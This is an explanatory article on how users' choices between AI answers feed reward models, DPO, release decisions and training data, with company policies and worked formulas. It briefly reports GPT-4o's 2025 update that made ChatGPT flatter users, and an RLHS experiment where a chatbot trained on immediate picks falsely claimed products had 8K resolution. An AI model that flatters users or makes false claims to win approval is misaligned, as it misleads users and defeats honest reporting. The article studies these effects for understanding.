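# Users choosing among several AI answers: how their picks shape model behaviour

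## What happens when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better?

Some AI products show a person two or more answers to one request, called candidates, and record which one the person chooses, called a pick. A screen that shows two candidates next to each other is a side-by-side comparison. Companies want picks because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, nobody can write human preferences down as a precise mathematical target, so recorded choices stand in for them. A company can use picks to train a model, to decide which version of a model to release, or to select answers for later training data. In each case, traits that win picks tend to become more common in later models, a tendency called selection pressure.

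Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow, and it shows two answers side by side. The left one is four sentences long. It gives overwatering as the most likely cause and asks how often the plant gets water. The right one has headings, five possible causes and a feeding schedule. Above them is a question, which on ChatGPT has read "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better", according to *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The user clicks the longer answer and carries on.

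That click is recorded in a fair amount of detail. Google's *Feedback*, the policy page for its AI Studio site, lists what the company stores: the conversation so far, every answer on the screen, the preferred one, any written comments, and details of the model behind the response and its settings. LMArena (2025), which runs a public website where people compare anonymous models, released about 140,000 conversations with similar fields. Each row contains the names of two models, both conversations, and one of four verdicts: the first model, the second, a tie, or both bad. On that site, a pick also affects the rest of the conversation, because the next two models continue from the winning answer.

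Neither list has a field for what happens to the plant, so if the gardener follows the feeding schedule and the tomato dies, the record still shows the feeding schedule as the preferred answer.

### Where the two answers come from

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and the process repeats. Two runs on the same request can diverge at the first word, and because every later draw depends on the text already there, they can end with a different layout or a different diagnosis. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. The candidate answers may also come from two different models. Another ChatGPT prompt, quoted in the forum post *Give users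 an option to opt out of response selection*, begins "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT."

A user's pick can only express a preference about ways in which the answers differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared several public collections of human choices. One of them, PRISM, used answers sampled from 21 models at high temperature, which differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. Another, Community Alignment, used sets of four answers from a single model asked for diverse values, and these differed more in content. If both tomato answers blame water when the real cause is a fungus, choosing between them can't correct the error.

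### From picks to a changed model

The standard way to train on picks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first produce a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers to requests. This training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to push the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones, until the scores predict reasonably well which answer people would prefer. In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them without people needing to read them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

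The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true quality that developers care about. Developers rarely use it alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them. The weights given to these signals shape the model's behaviour.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N candidate answers, say 16, and the system keeps only the one the reward model scores highest. When N is small, a person can make the choice instead. Developers can then train on the chosen answers, which is one way earlier picks can determine a later model's training data.

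### Who is doing the choosing

Three different selections can happen around the gardener's click, and it is easy to run them together.

Users choose among very few answers. ChatGPT's comparison shows two, and participants in PRISM saw up to four. A user's knowledge and impatience can affect the choice, and so can a small screen. One user complained in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* that the two panes cut off text on a tablet, so reading either answer meant scrolling sideways.

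A reward model can choose among hundreds of candidate answers in the user's place. It also scores answers unlike any that people have compared. In doing so, it can turn a slight preference into a fixed rule. For example, if people pick the longer answer slightly more often than not, a reward model that has learned this can favour length in every answer it scores.

Finally, a company can add up what users did to choose between versions of a model. It usually does this with an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly assigned groups of users and compares their behaviour. OpenAI says it runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The combined results help the company decide which model everyone gets, even if no single pick is used for training.

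A user cannot tell whether a pick will help train future models or only measure how models compare. Lambert notes that this depends on the application. The statement "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better" could refer to either use.

### Picks, traces and thumbs

The gardener's click was an explicit pick, made in answer to a question on the screen. Companies and researchers also infer preferences from implicit picks, which are things people do for their own reasons, such as copying an answer, accepting a suggested edit or asking for another try. Implicit picks are harder to interpret. A user who presses ChatGPT's "Try again" button may have found the first answer poor or may just be curious. The button replaces the earlier answer, according to a reply in the forum thread *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, so the user may never see the two versions together.

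A user's silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying an answer as the result of both liking it and bothering to act. Someone who reads a perfect answer and closes the window liked it but didn't act. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as a failure will therefore partly learn which answers people want to paste elsewhere.

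Follow-up messages carry more information, though they are unreliable too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of real chat logs for replies that contained feedback. Training a model on the content of those replies helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model from a user's past sessions, assumes only that users' interventions raise their satisfaction on average. In any one conversation, the model may misread the feedback, or the user may have moved on to the next part of the task.

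Users can also rate a single answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's reply, on the grounds that hearts are plentiful enough at scale, easy to interpret, and correlated with users coming back. But a heart doesn't show whether the user would have liked another answer more. Picking between two answers shows which one the user prefers, but not whether either is any good. That was the complaint in *Stupid Feature*, after ChatGPT gave two wrong answers and asked which was better. Lambert makes the same point about training data generally, saying that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the one next to it.

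Some studies fall in between. PRISM's participants scored each answer from 1 to 100, which makes the data ratings, but they did so with several answers to the same prompt in view, which makes them comparisons as well. They were also raters, meaning people recruited to judge answers, where a user is someone with a question of their own. (PRISM blurs this as well, since its raters wrote their own prompts.)

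Much of the published evidence concerns ratings and does not automatically apply to picks between answers. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI reported that the update added a reward based on user feedback, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In its account, the company mentions side-by-side preferences only as one of the measures it uses in A/B tests. Using the episode as evidence of how picks affect training therefore requires an inference, though it may be correct.

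### In what sense the pressure is hidden

The question is large and interrupts people, and some of them resent it. Users can't see which traits their choices reward. For example, if a gardener chooses an answer for its explanation of yellow leaves, the model may learn something about headings instead.

The developers did not write those traits down as goals either. Paid raters often work from long, detailed instructions, but even these can leave the standard to the individual. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, defined "helpful" for raters as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Chatbot users normally get less guidance than that. A company can also act on users' combined picks without explaining what they favoured. In August 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it had found users "tend to prefer" but, as Digital Trends (2024) reported, declined to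 specify how it differed from the previous one.

Asking people what they want does not reliably reveal which traits their ratings favour. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the PRISM ratings, in which 1,396 participants first reported how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness. Of the features measured, length had the strongest link to their ratings, though the survey had never mentioned it. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100. Phrases expressing caution were associated with almost no increase (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

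Length explains only part of the ratings. A participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points, and the twelve measured features, the model's identity and the answer's position together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. People who said they valued a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. They seem to have known roughly what they wanted, but much less about which cues they used to recognize it.

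These traits are hidden by default, but developers can recover some of them afterwards. Movva and colleagues built a tool that does this. It found that in picks from LMArena's site, on requests without an objectively correct answer, refusing was associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower. In an older collection of comparisons by paid raters, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing was associated with a 14-point drop. A developer who pools the two collections, as is common practice, may be training a model on contradictory preferences about refusals that no one consciously expressed.

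### What looked better at the time

A good argument for trusting users' picks is that judging an answer is usually much easier than writing one. People who could never draft a decent contract summary can often tell a clear one from a muddled one. For tone, layout or a birthday poem, whether users like the answer when they read it is most of what matters.

A user's pick records which answer looked better at that moment, which may not be the one that was correct or useful. This becomes a problem when an answer's value depends on something the user cannot check yet. A gardener choosing between two feeding schedules, for example, cannot judge them until the plant has responded, weeks after the click. Worse, much of what the user knows about the subject comes from the answers themselves, so an answer can win by making the user expect too much.

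Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a small version of this situation. A chatbot advised customers choosing among three products, and only the chatbot could see the full table of features. A simulated customer then compared two consultations and picked the better one before learning whether the purchase met its needs. The researchers rated the real outcome separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option's.

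As training on these immediate picks continued, satisfaction rose steadily while the real outcome fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. When the judge saw a simulated outcome before choosing, both measures rose. A language model played the customers and made all the picks used in training, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't estimate how often real users would reward a false claim like the one about 8K.

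## Which products record users' choices, and what do their makers say they do with them?

Companies that show users two or more answers usually explain what happens to the user's choice in a privacy policy or help page. They write these documents largely to set out what they are allowed to do, so the usual wording is "we may use". That wording allows a company to train on users' choices, but users can't tell from it whether the company has ever done so.

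Lambert cautions that some applications train on users' picks while others use them only to compare models, and that caution applies to most of these products. He also notes that professional workforces currently generate the preference data for the most popular language models. He puts a fairly small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with the data delivered over roughly six weeks. Users' picks presumably cost much less, which gives companies a motive to train on them but doesn't show that they do.

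### ChatGPT and Codex

For evaluation, OpenAI is on record. It lists side-by-side preferences among the measures it checks in A/B tests before a release.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people with individual accounts can opt out of having their new conversations used for training. But if they then give feedback on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. The company gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as an example and doesn't say whether a pick on the two-answer screen also counts. The wording on one version of that screen, "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", suggests that it does. If so, picking an answer would allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out.

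OpenAI has trained on feedback from ChatGPT in at least one case. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, describes it, citing the company's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI took answers that users had reported as non-factual, added comparisons from additional labelling, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts.

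OpenAI's more general account, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, lists three sources of training data, including information that "our users, human trainers, and researchers provide or generate". That could cover a pasted essay, a paid trainer's judgement or a user's pick between two answers, but OpenAI doesn't mention such picks separately. That it trains on them is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because OpenAI said on an earlier version of the screen that the choice would "help make ChatGPT better".

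Since June 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had a feature called Best-of-N, which produces several solutions to one programming task. The user can then "pick the best approach", according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Programmers have reason to choose carefully because they have to work with the code afterwards. OpenAI may train on Codex tasks unless the user opts out, and a separate setting covers the full environments in which Codex works. Neither rule covers the choice itself, so here too it is an inference that OpenAI learns from which solution a programmer keeps. OpenAI also gave the feature to Enterprise customers, whose data it doesn't train on by default.

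### Google AI Studio and the Gemini app

Google has two relevant products with separate rules. AI Studio, its site for trying out and building with its models, occasionally shows two responses and asks which one the user prefers. Google calls this Inline Preference Voting. A second mode, Build Arena, collects votes comparing software the models have written. Google stores each of these votes with the user's instructions, the generated code and what the code produced.

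Google says the votes help it understand which outputs people find most helpful, and that it collects the data "to make informed decisions about our models and features". These statements describe evaluation. On training, Google says only that feedback helps it develop "machine learning technologies", a broad phrase that could include fitting a reward model to the votes, but also many other uses.

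Google is more explicit about the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its attached Q&A, updated in August 2026, a setting called Keep Activity controls most uses of a person's chats. When the setting is on, Google saves the person's activity, including feedback, and uses it to train generative models, among other purposes. When it is off, Google doesn't use new chats to improve its models unless the person submits feedback.

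In that case, Google also collects the last 24 hours of the person's chats, including any uploaded files and data from connected apps that those chats contain. Specially trained teams review the material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Someone who reports a bad recipe in the evening may therefore also submit questions they asked about a rash that morning. Google wrote these rules for feedback in general, so they probably also cover a pick between two answers.

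### Midjourney's grid and its ranking pages

Users of Midjourney, an image generator, choose between images as part of ordinary use. Its 2023 documentation, in a copy posted by IvanCampos (2023), describes a grid of four low-resolution images with buttons labelled U1 to U4, each of which enlarges one of them. A user who enlarges one image implicitly picks it over the other three.

The *Midjourney Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which covers version 7 of the model, records no information on whether Midjourney trains on data from its own products. Many people assume that it trains on users' picks. In April 2023 the AI researcher Jim Fan, quoted by Willison (2023), guessed, quite plausibly, that the company was running possibly the largest RLHF effort for any image generator, because it would make no sense to waste a signal so easy to collect.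 Lambert writes that Midjourney and similar companies do fine-tune their models on users' selections, but he gives no source.

Midjourney is far more open about its "rating parties", separate pages where volunteers compare two images at a time. In *High-res rating*, it asks users to rank pairs "to improve the model" and says the results will help tune it. Before version 8, Midjourney said it had made the images plain, and in some cases bad, so that its system could learn what the community wanted. It used an earlier round, for version 7, to calibrate its personalization, which adapts images to one person's taste.

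Midjourney has also admitted that learning from users' votes can make a model worse. While preparing a video model, it told users in *Real video ranking* that "some people clearly like artifacts too much", meaning the visible flaws in generated output, and that using the rankings was sometimes raising the model's error rate. As a compromise, it asked people to rank real videos from around the internet instead. Midjourney published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

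### Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is LMArena's public comparison site. People go there to compare models, and their votes feed a popular benchmark.

Other developers can train on the conversations and votes that LMArena has released, so a vote cast to compare two models can shape how a third behaves.

### Claude, Grok and Meta AI

The documented signals for these three chatbots are mostly users' reactions to a single answer. The policies are still relevant because they show what a company thinks it may do with a user's click.

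When a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It removes the link to the user's ID, and may then use the feedback to train models, study users' behaviour or analyse how well the service works. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported in 2024 that Anthropic did not train on users' requests by default, but treated a thumbs rating as "explicit permission" to use that response. Users now also have a general setting for training, but feedback still has its own rules. *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*, an entry on the terms-monitoring site ConductAtlas, interprets Anthropic's terms as allowing training on rated conversations even after a user opts out. A similar exception applies to business customers, as Anthropic may train on chats they submit through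 the thumbs buttons, according to its *Is my data used for training?*.

xAI (2025), which developed Grok, warned that it might train on feedback from people who had opted out. The social network X, where Grok is also available, says it may train on the whole conversation when such users submit feedback, and recommends that anyone who objects not submit any. Under the newer *Terms of Service* from SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), dated October 2026, people who log in can choose whether their content trains models, while people who use Grok without logging in grant full rights to their content where the law permits. Users also assign the company all rights in their feedback. An xAI privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, counted a thumbs rating as feedback under the terms, so a Grok user who clicks thumbs-down may be assigning the company any intellectual property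 in that rating.

Meta AI has a heart reaction, which Meta's researchers have tried using as a training signal. Outsiders have had less information about the company's main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship at the time.

### Documented and inferred uses

Companies have recently disclosed little about what they do with users' picks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, added questions about usage data, which companies collect from people using their products. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

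The scorers also did not count permission to use data as disclosure of its use. xAI's privacy policy let the company use thumbs ratings to "develop and improve our Service", but the scorers gave it 0 on usage data because this didn't directly answer whether such data went into the model. OpenAI also scored 0 on a related question about how it acquires data. Its answer for o3, in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, was the familiar statement about information that users, trainers and researchers provide.

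In the table, "stated" means the company says it does what the entry describes, "permitted" means its terms allow it, and "inferred" means the conclusion rests on broader wording or outsiders' reasoning.

| Product | What the user sees | What the company logs | Training use | Evaluation use | Can the user decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT comparison | Two answers | The preference; with feedback, the whole conversation | Permitted for feedback, inferred for picks | Stated | Users report skipping it, and ask for an off switch |
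| Codex Best-of-N | Several solutions to one task | Tasks; unclear for the choice | Permitted for tasks, inferred for picks | Unclear | Can opt out of training on tasks; business accounts are out by default |
| Google AI Studio | Two responses, or competing software | Prompts, files, all options, the vote, model details | Inferred from "machine learning technologies" | Stated | Yes, voting is voluntary |
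| Gemini app | Answers open to feedback | Feedback; with Keep Activity off, also the last 24 hours of chats | Stated | Permitted | Yes, by withholding feedback and turning the setting off |
| Midjourney grid | Four images | Undisclosed | Inferred | Unclear | Unclear |
| Midjourney rating pages | Two images | The vote | Stated | Unclear | Yes, the pages are optional and have a skip key |
| Arena | Two anonymous models' answers | Both conversations, model names, the verdict | Possible for anyone using the published data | Stated | Voters can call a tie or stay away |
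| Claude | Thumbs on one answer | The whole conversation, for up to five years | Permitted | Permitted | Yes, by not rating |
| Grok | Thumbs on one answer | The rating and the conversation | Permitted | Permitted | Yes, by not rating |
| Meta AI | A heart on one answer | The reaction | Researchers have tried it | Unclear | Yes, by not reacting |

Midjourney's rating pages, which people visit specifically to rank images, are the only entry in the table with a stated training use for side-by-side picks. ChatGPT and AI Studio show comparisons that interrupt users' own work. The companies have said clearly that they use the results of these comparisons for evaluation, but have been vague about other uses.

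### Saying no

A product may let users skip a choice between answers but not opt out of having their conversations used for training, or the reverse. AI Studio users can ignore a request to vote, and Midjourney's raters can press the 3 key when they can't decide.

Some ChatGPT users have complained that they can't turn the comparisons off. The person who started *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* objected to doing unpaid testing and deletes the chat whenever a comparison appears. Another user, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, reports skipping both answers when short of time, or picking one at random. OpenAI loses one data point when a user skips, but a random pick is worse because it looks the same in the record as a considered one.

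Other complaints describe choices that could have revealed almost nothing about what users prefer. *Stupid Feature* describes a choice between two wrong answers and another between answers that differed only in whether the first word had a capital letter. In *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"*, a user reports clicking an odd-looking response "for fun" and then finding the later messages in a long, personal conversation missing. People go to forums when something annoys them, so these complaints don't show how often such problems occur. Lambert, who has no obvious grievance, says the two answers in a ChatGPT comparison he received were so close in content that a preference between them would be mostly noise.

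The rules on feedback could also affect which conversations companies learn from. OpenAI, Google and xAI all let feedback override an opt-out. Google tells AI Studio users not to submit feedback on conversations that contain sensitive or personal information, and X advises privacy-minded people not to give feedback at all. If users followed this advice, conversations about illness, debt or a failing marriage would be rarer in the feedback than in ordinary use, and models would get less correction on those subjects. That depends on people reading the policies, and probably few do.

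### What the buttons leave out

Users can only give the feedback that the interface allows. Cooper and Zafiroglu studied this in ChatGPT, using a May 2023 survey of 526 users and an analysis of the feedback features. At that time, users could give a thumbs up or thumbs down, write a comment, or regenerate an answer and mark the new one as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, the researchers note, ChatGPT was also asking some users to choose between two answers.

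The quickest methods got the most use. Of the respondents, 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 63% had rated a regenerated answer and 29% had written a comment. These rates don't represent ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback, partly on forums for AI enthusiasts, and more than three-quarters of the sample was under 35. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the three methods, about a third had not known they could.

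Some limits on feedback come from how the product works and are easy to miss. A person has to use ChatGPT before giving it feedback, so a teacher who marks essays that ChatGPT wrote can't rate them in the product. Users also respond individually, and the interface discourages them from discussing an answer or objecting to it as a group. Of the 152 people who had written comments, only 11% reported any follow-up from OpenAI.

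Users also couldn't revise their feedback later. For the gardener, this limit matters most. When the plant dies three weeks after the click, the gardener has learned something worth recording but can no longer record it. Asking the same question again doesn't help much, because the model will probably write a different answer.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it invited reports of harmful outputs and unfamiliar risks, and ran a competition with prizes of $500 in credits for using its models. But people in the survey said they wrote comments mainly to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product and report bugs. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the interface's design, which they think steers people towards performance. The survey can't establish that, because everyone in it had used the same interface,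 and users may simply care most about the task they are trying to do.

Their description of what the buttons can express holds up better, and it applies even more to the two-answer screen than to the features they surveyed. A comment box lets someone write that an answer is dangerous, or that it insults a group of people who will never see it. Choosing between two answers can't convey either complaint unless one of them avoids the problem. Cooper and Zafiroglu therefore argue for discussions with the public, including people who don't use the products, about what these systems are for, rather than recruiting more people to press the same buttons. OpenAI and Anthropic have both experimented with public deliberation, but the researchers consider those projects peripheral to the feedback that companies collect through the interface every day.

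## How does a pick change the model?

Users' picks can affect a model in four ways. Developers can use them to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, train a model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, or consider the picks when making release decisions. Chosen answers can also end up in a later model's training data, sometimes at a different company.

To compare the routes, suppose a chatbot gives every owner of a yellowing tomato plant the same diagnosis, overwatering, in one of two styles. In the confident style it states the diagnosis without hedging, and in the plain style it says overwatering is the most likely cause. At the start, 10% of its answers are confident. Users mildly prefer the confident style: when they see one answer in each style, they pick the confident one 60% of the time.

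### From picks to scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to picks, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) shows that only the gap between the scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B)

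A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from users' picks. Users pick the confident style 60 times for every 40 times they pick the plain one, a ratio of 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.405.

Training finds such gaps from the record of picks. For each pick, the training software computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

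loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. Scoring the chosen answer 2 points higher cuts the loss to 0.13, and scoring it 2 points lower raises the loss to 2.13, so a large mistake raises the loss far more than an equally large success lowers it. Suppose users compare a confident answer with a plain one in 100 pairs and pick the confident one 60 times. The average loss is lowest when the model scores the confident answers 0.405 points higher. A wider gap would add more loss on the 40 plain picks than it removed on the other 60.

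Lambert explains that developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. They normally train it on each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting. Most pairs of answers appear in the data only once, so each of those pairs has a single vote and shows no disagreement. The 60% appears only across many pairs, and a reward model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can start to memorize the individual votes.

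A single score per answer also doesn't show whether users disagreed with each other. The gap between the two styles' scores would be 0.405 whether every user picked the confident style 60% of the time, or 60% of users always picked it and 40% never did.

### From scores to habits

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. With nothing to hold it back, this would end with the top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

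objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, and β sets the price of each nat. Lambert derives the exact solution. The reward r can be rewritten as β × ln exp(r/β), which lets the two terms merge into a single KL divergence, this time between the new model and a reweighted copy of the old one. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two sides match. The best possible model is therefore the reweighted copy:

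new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

The tomato chatbot's odds of giving a confident answer start at 1 to 9. The formula multiplies those odds by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Confident answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
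| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

Users' preferences are the same in every row. They would still take the plain answer 40% of the time if they saw both, but at β = 0.1 the chatbot gives it only 13% of the time. A mild preference has become a near-uniform habit, and the reward model made no mistake along the way. (Over-optimization, in which higher scores stop meaning better answers, is a separate problem.)

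This outcome is defensible if each user prefers the confident answer six times out of ten, because a chatbot that is always confident will then please everyone more often than one that mixes its styles. That argument fails if the 40% are particular people who reliably want the plain answer. They will almost never get it, and the training doesn't account for this because the reward model gives each answer a single score.

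The table shows where training would end up if it reached the exact optimum on this one reward. Actual training can stop earlier, and a company that combines several reward signals, as OpenAI says it does, may have another signal that counteracts this one. Whether a β of 0.1 is small depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### Training on picks without a reward model

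Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without training a separate reward model. It starts by turning the formula for the optimum around. If the best model's probabilities depend on the rewards, then the rewards can be read off the probabilities:

r = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

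loss = −ln σ(β × ln[new(chosen) / old(chosen)] − β × ln[new(rejected) / old(rejected)])

where σ(z) is shorthand for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training on this loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The push is strongest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. With enough picks from the tomato owners, the odds of a confident answer again grow by a factor of 1.5 to the power 1/β.

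The loss depends only on the two answers' relative probabilities, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each start with a probability of 10%, and training takes them to 8% and 2%. The loss falls because the chosen answer is now four times as likely as the rejected one, but the missing 10 percentage points have gone to answers that no user compared. Lambert calls this preference displacement. He says its practical effect is not well understood, though it may help explain why reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons.

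DPO also learns from existing answers, often written by an earlier model or a different one. When a user's pick is used in training months later, the model may no longer write anything like the two answers the user compared. Some variants of DPO therefore generate fresh answers during training and get new preferences for them, usually from another model. DPO is still popular because it is much simpler to run.

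Careless clicking makes these methods less effective, but they still work. If a fifth of the tomato owners picked at random, the confident style would win 58% of mixed pairs instead of 60%, and the gap would shrink from 0.405 to 0.32. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would still use the confident style about 74% of the time. One variant, conservative DPO, accounts for careless clicking by assuming that a set percentage of the recorded picks are wrong. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have no rejected answer to compare against, so Lambert points to Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a separate algorithm that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

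### Learning from accepted suggestions

The clearest documented case of training on users' choices comes from programming. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains on whether programmers accept these suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company doesn't need to pay anyone for labels.

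In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model trained on this reward should therefore show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

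The training method, policy gradient, varies the model's behaviour at random and then makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Each update requires suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release every new version to users before it can train the next. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described it.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) suggests that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming the number of requests stayed the same. The improvement was mostly fewer interruptions, and it came from a reward that penalized unwanted suggestions. Picks between two answers can't penalize unwanted responses in this way, because one of the answers always wins.

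Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes turning users' responses into reward signals and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. Users are accepting, rejecting or otherwise reacting to one model's work rather than picking between candidates, but the example shows that their choices can change a model within hours.

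### Choosing which version to release

Suppose a company compares two versions of the tomato chatbot that differ only in how often they sound confident: 10% of answers for the current version and 30% for the new one. When their answers are shown side by side, most pairs match in style, and each version wins half of those. Only the new version is confident in 27% of pairs, and only the current one in 7%. If users pick the confident answer in 60% of these mismatched pairs, the new version wins 52% of all comparisons.

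Few people would notice an edge that small, but a company with millions of users can measure it easily. With 10,000 picks, a 52% win rate is four standard errors above an even split, which is far too large a gap to attribute to chance. If the company releases the winning version, the share of confident answers triples for all users at once.

Release decisions are also cruder than training. A reward model can, at least in principle, learn that users like one trait and dislike another, but a release decision accepts or rejects a whole version. If a version wins on tone, its other traits are released too, including faults that were too rare to affect the picks. Developers can also choose only among versions they have already built. But if they tried ten variations, kept the most popular, and repeated this for the next release, they would be selecting for popularity even if they had never included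 it in a reward.

### Chosen answers as training data

On the last route, the chosen answer itself becomes training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of JourneyDB, a public dataset containing only Midjourney images that users chose to enlarge. Anyone who trains a model on it is training on users' picks, without a reward model or a record of the other three images in each grid.

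To study what happens when this repeats, Ferbach and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula from two candidates to K of them:

P(candidate k is picked) = exp(r(k)) / (sum of exp(r) over all K candidates)

They then suppose that the next model learns to reproduce the picked answers exactly. Its probability of giving an answer x is the old probability times a factor H:

H(x) = the average of K × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over K − 1 other answers)

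The average is over the other answers that might have appeared alongside x. H is above 1 for answers that win more than their share of picks and below 1 for those that win less. It cannot exceed K, because an answer can at most win every time it appears.

With two candidates, the tomato chatbot is simple enough to work out by hand. If a share p of its answers are confident, both candidates are confident with probability p², and a confident answer is bound to win. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and the confident answer wins 60% of those. Adding the two gives

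new p = p² + 1.2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

The share therefore rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round of retraining and 13.9% after two. It passes 50% on the twelfth round and 90% on the twenty-second. More candidates speed this up. With four, the share reaches 12.9% after the first round, and with a very large number it reaches 14.3%.

The share grows fastest in the middle. A round adds 1.8 percentage points when 10% of answers are confident, 5 points when half are, and 1.8 again at 90%. This is an instance of the paper's main result, which says that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least

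((K − 1) / K) × the variance of exp(r) / the highest value of exp(r)

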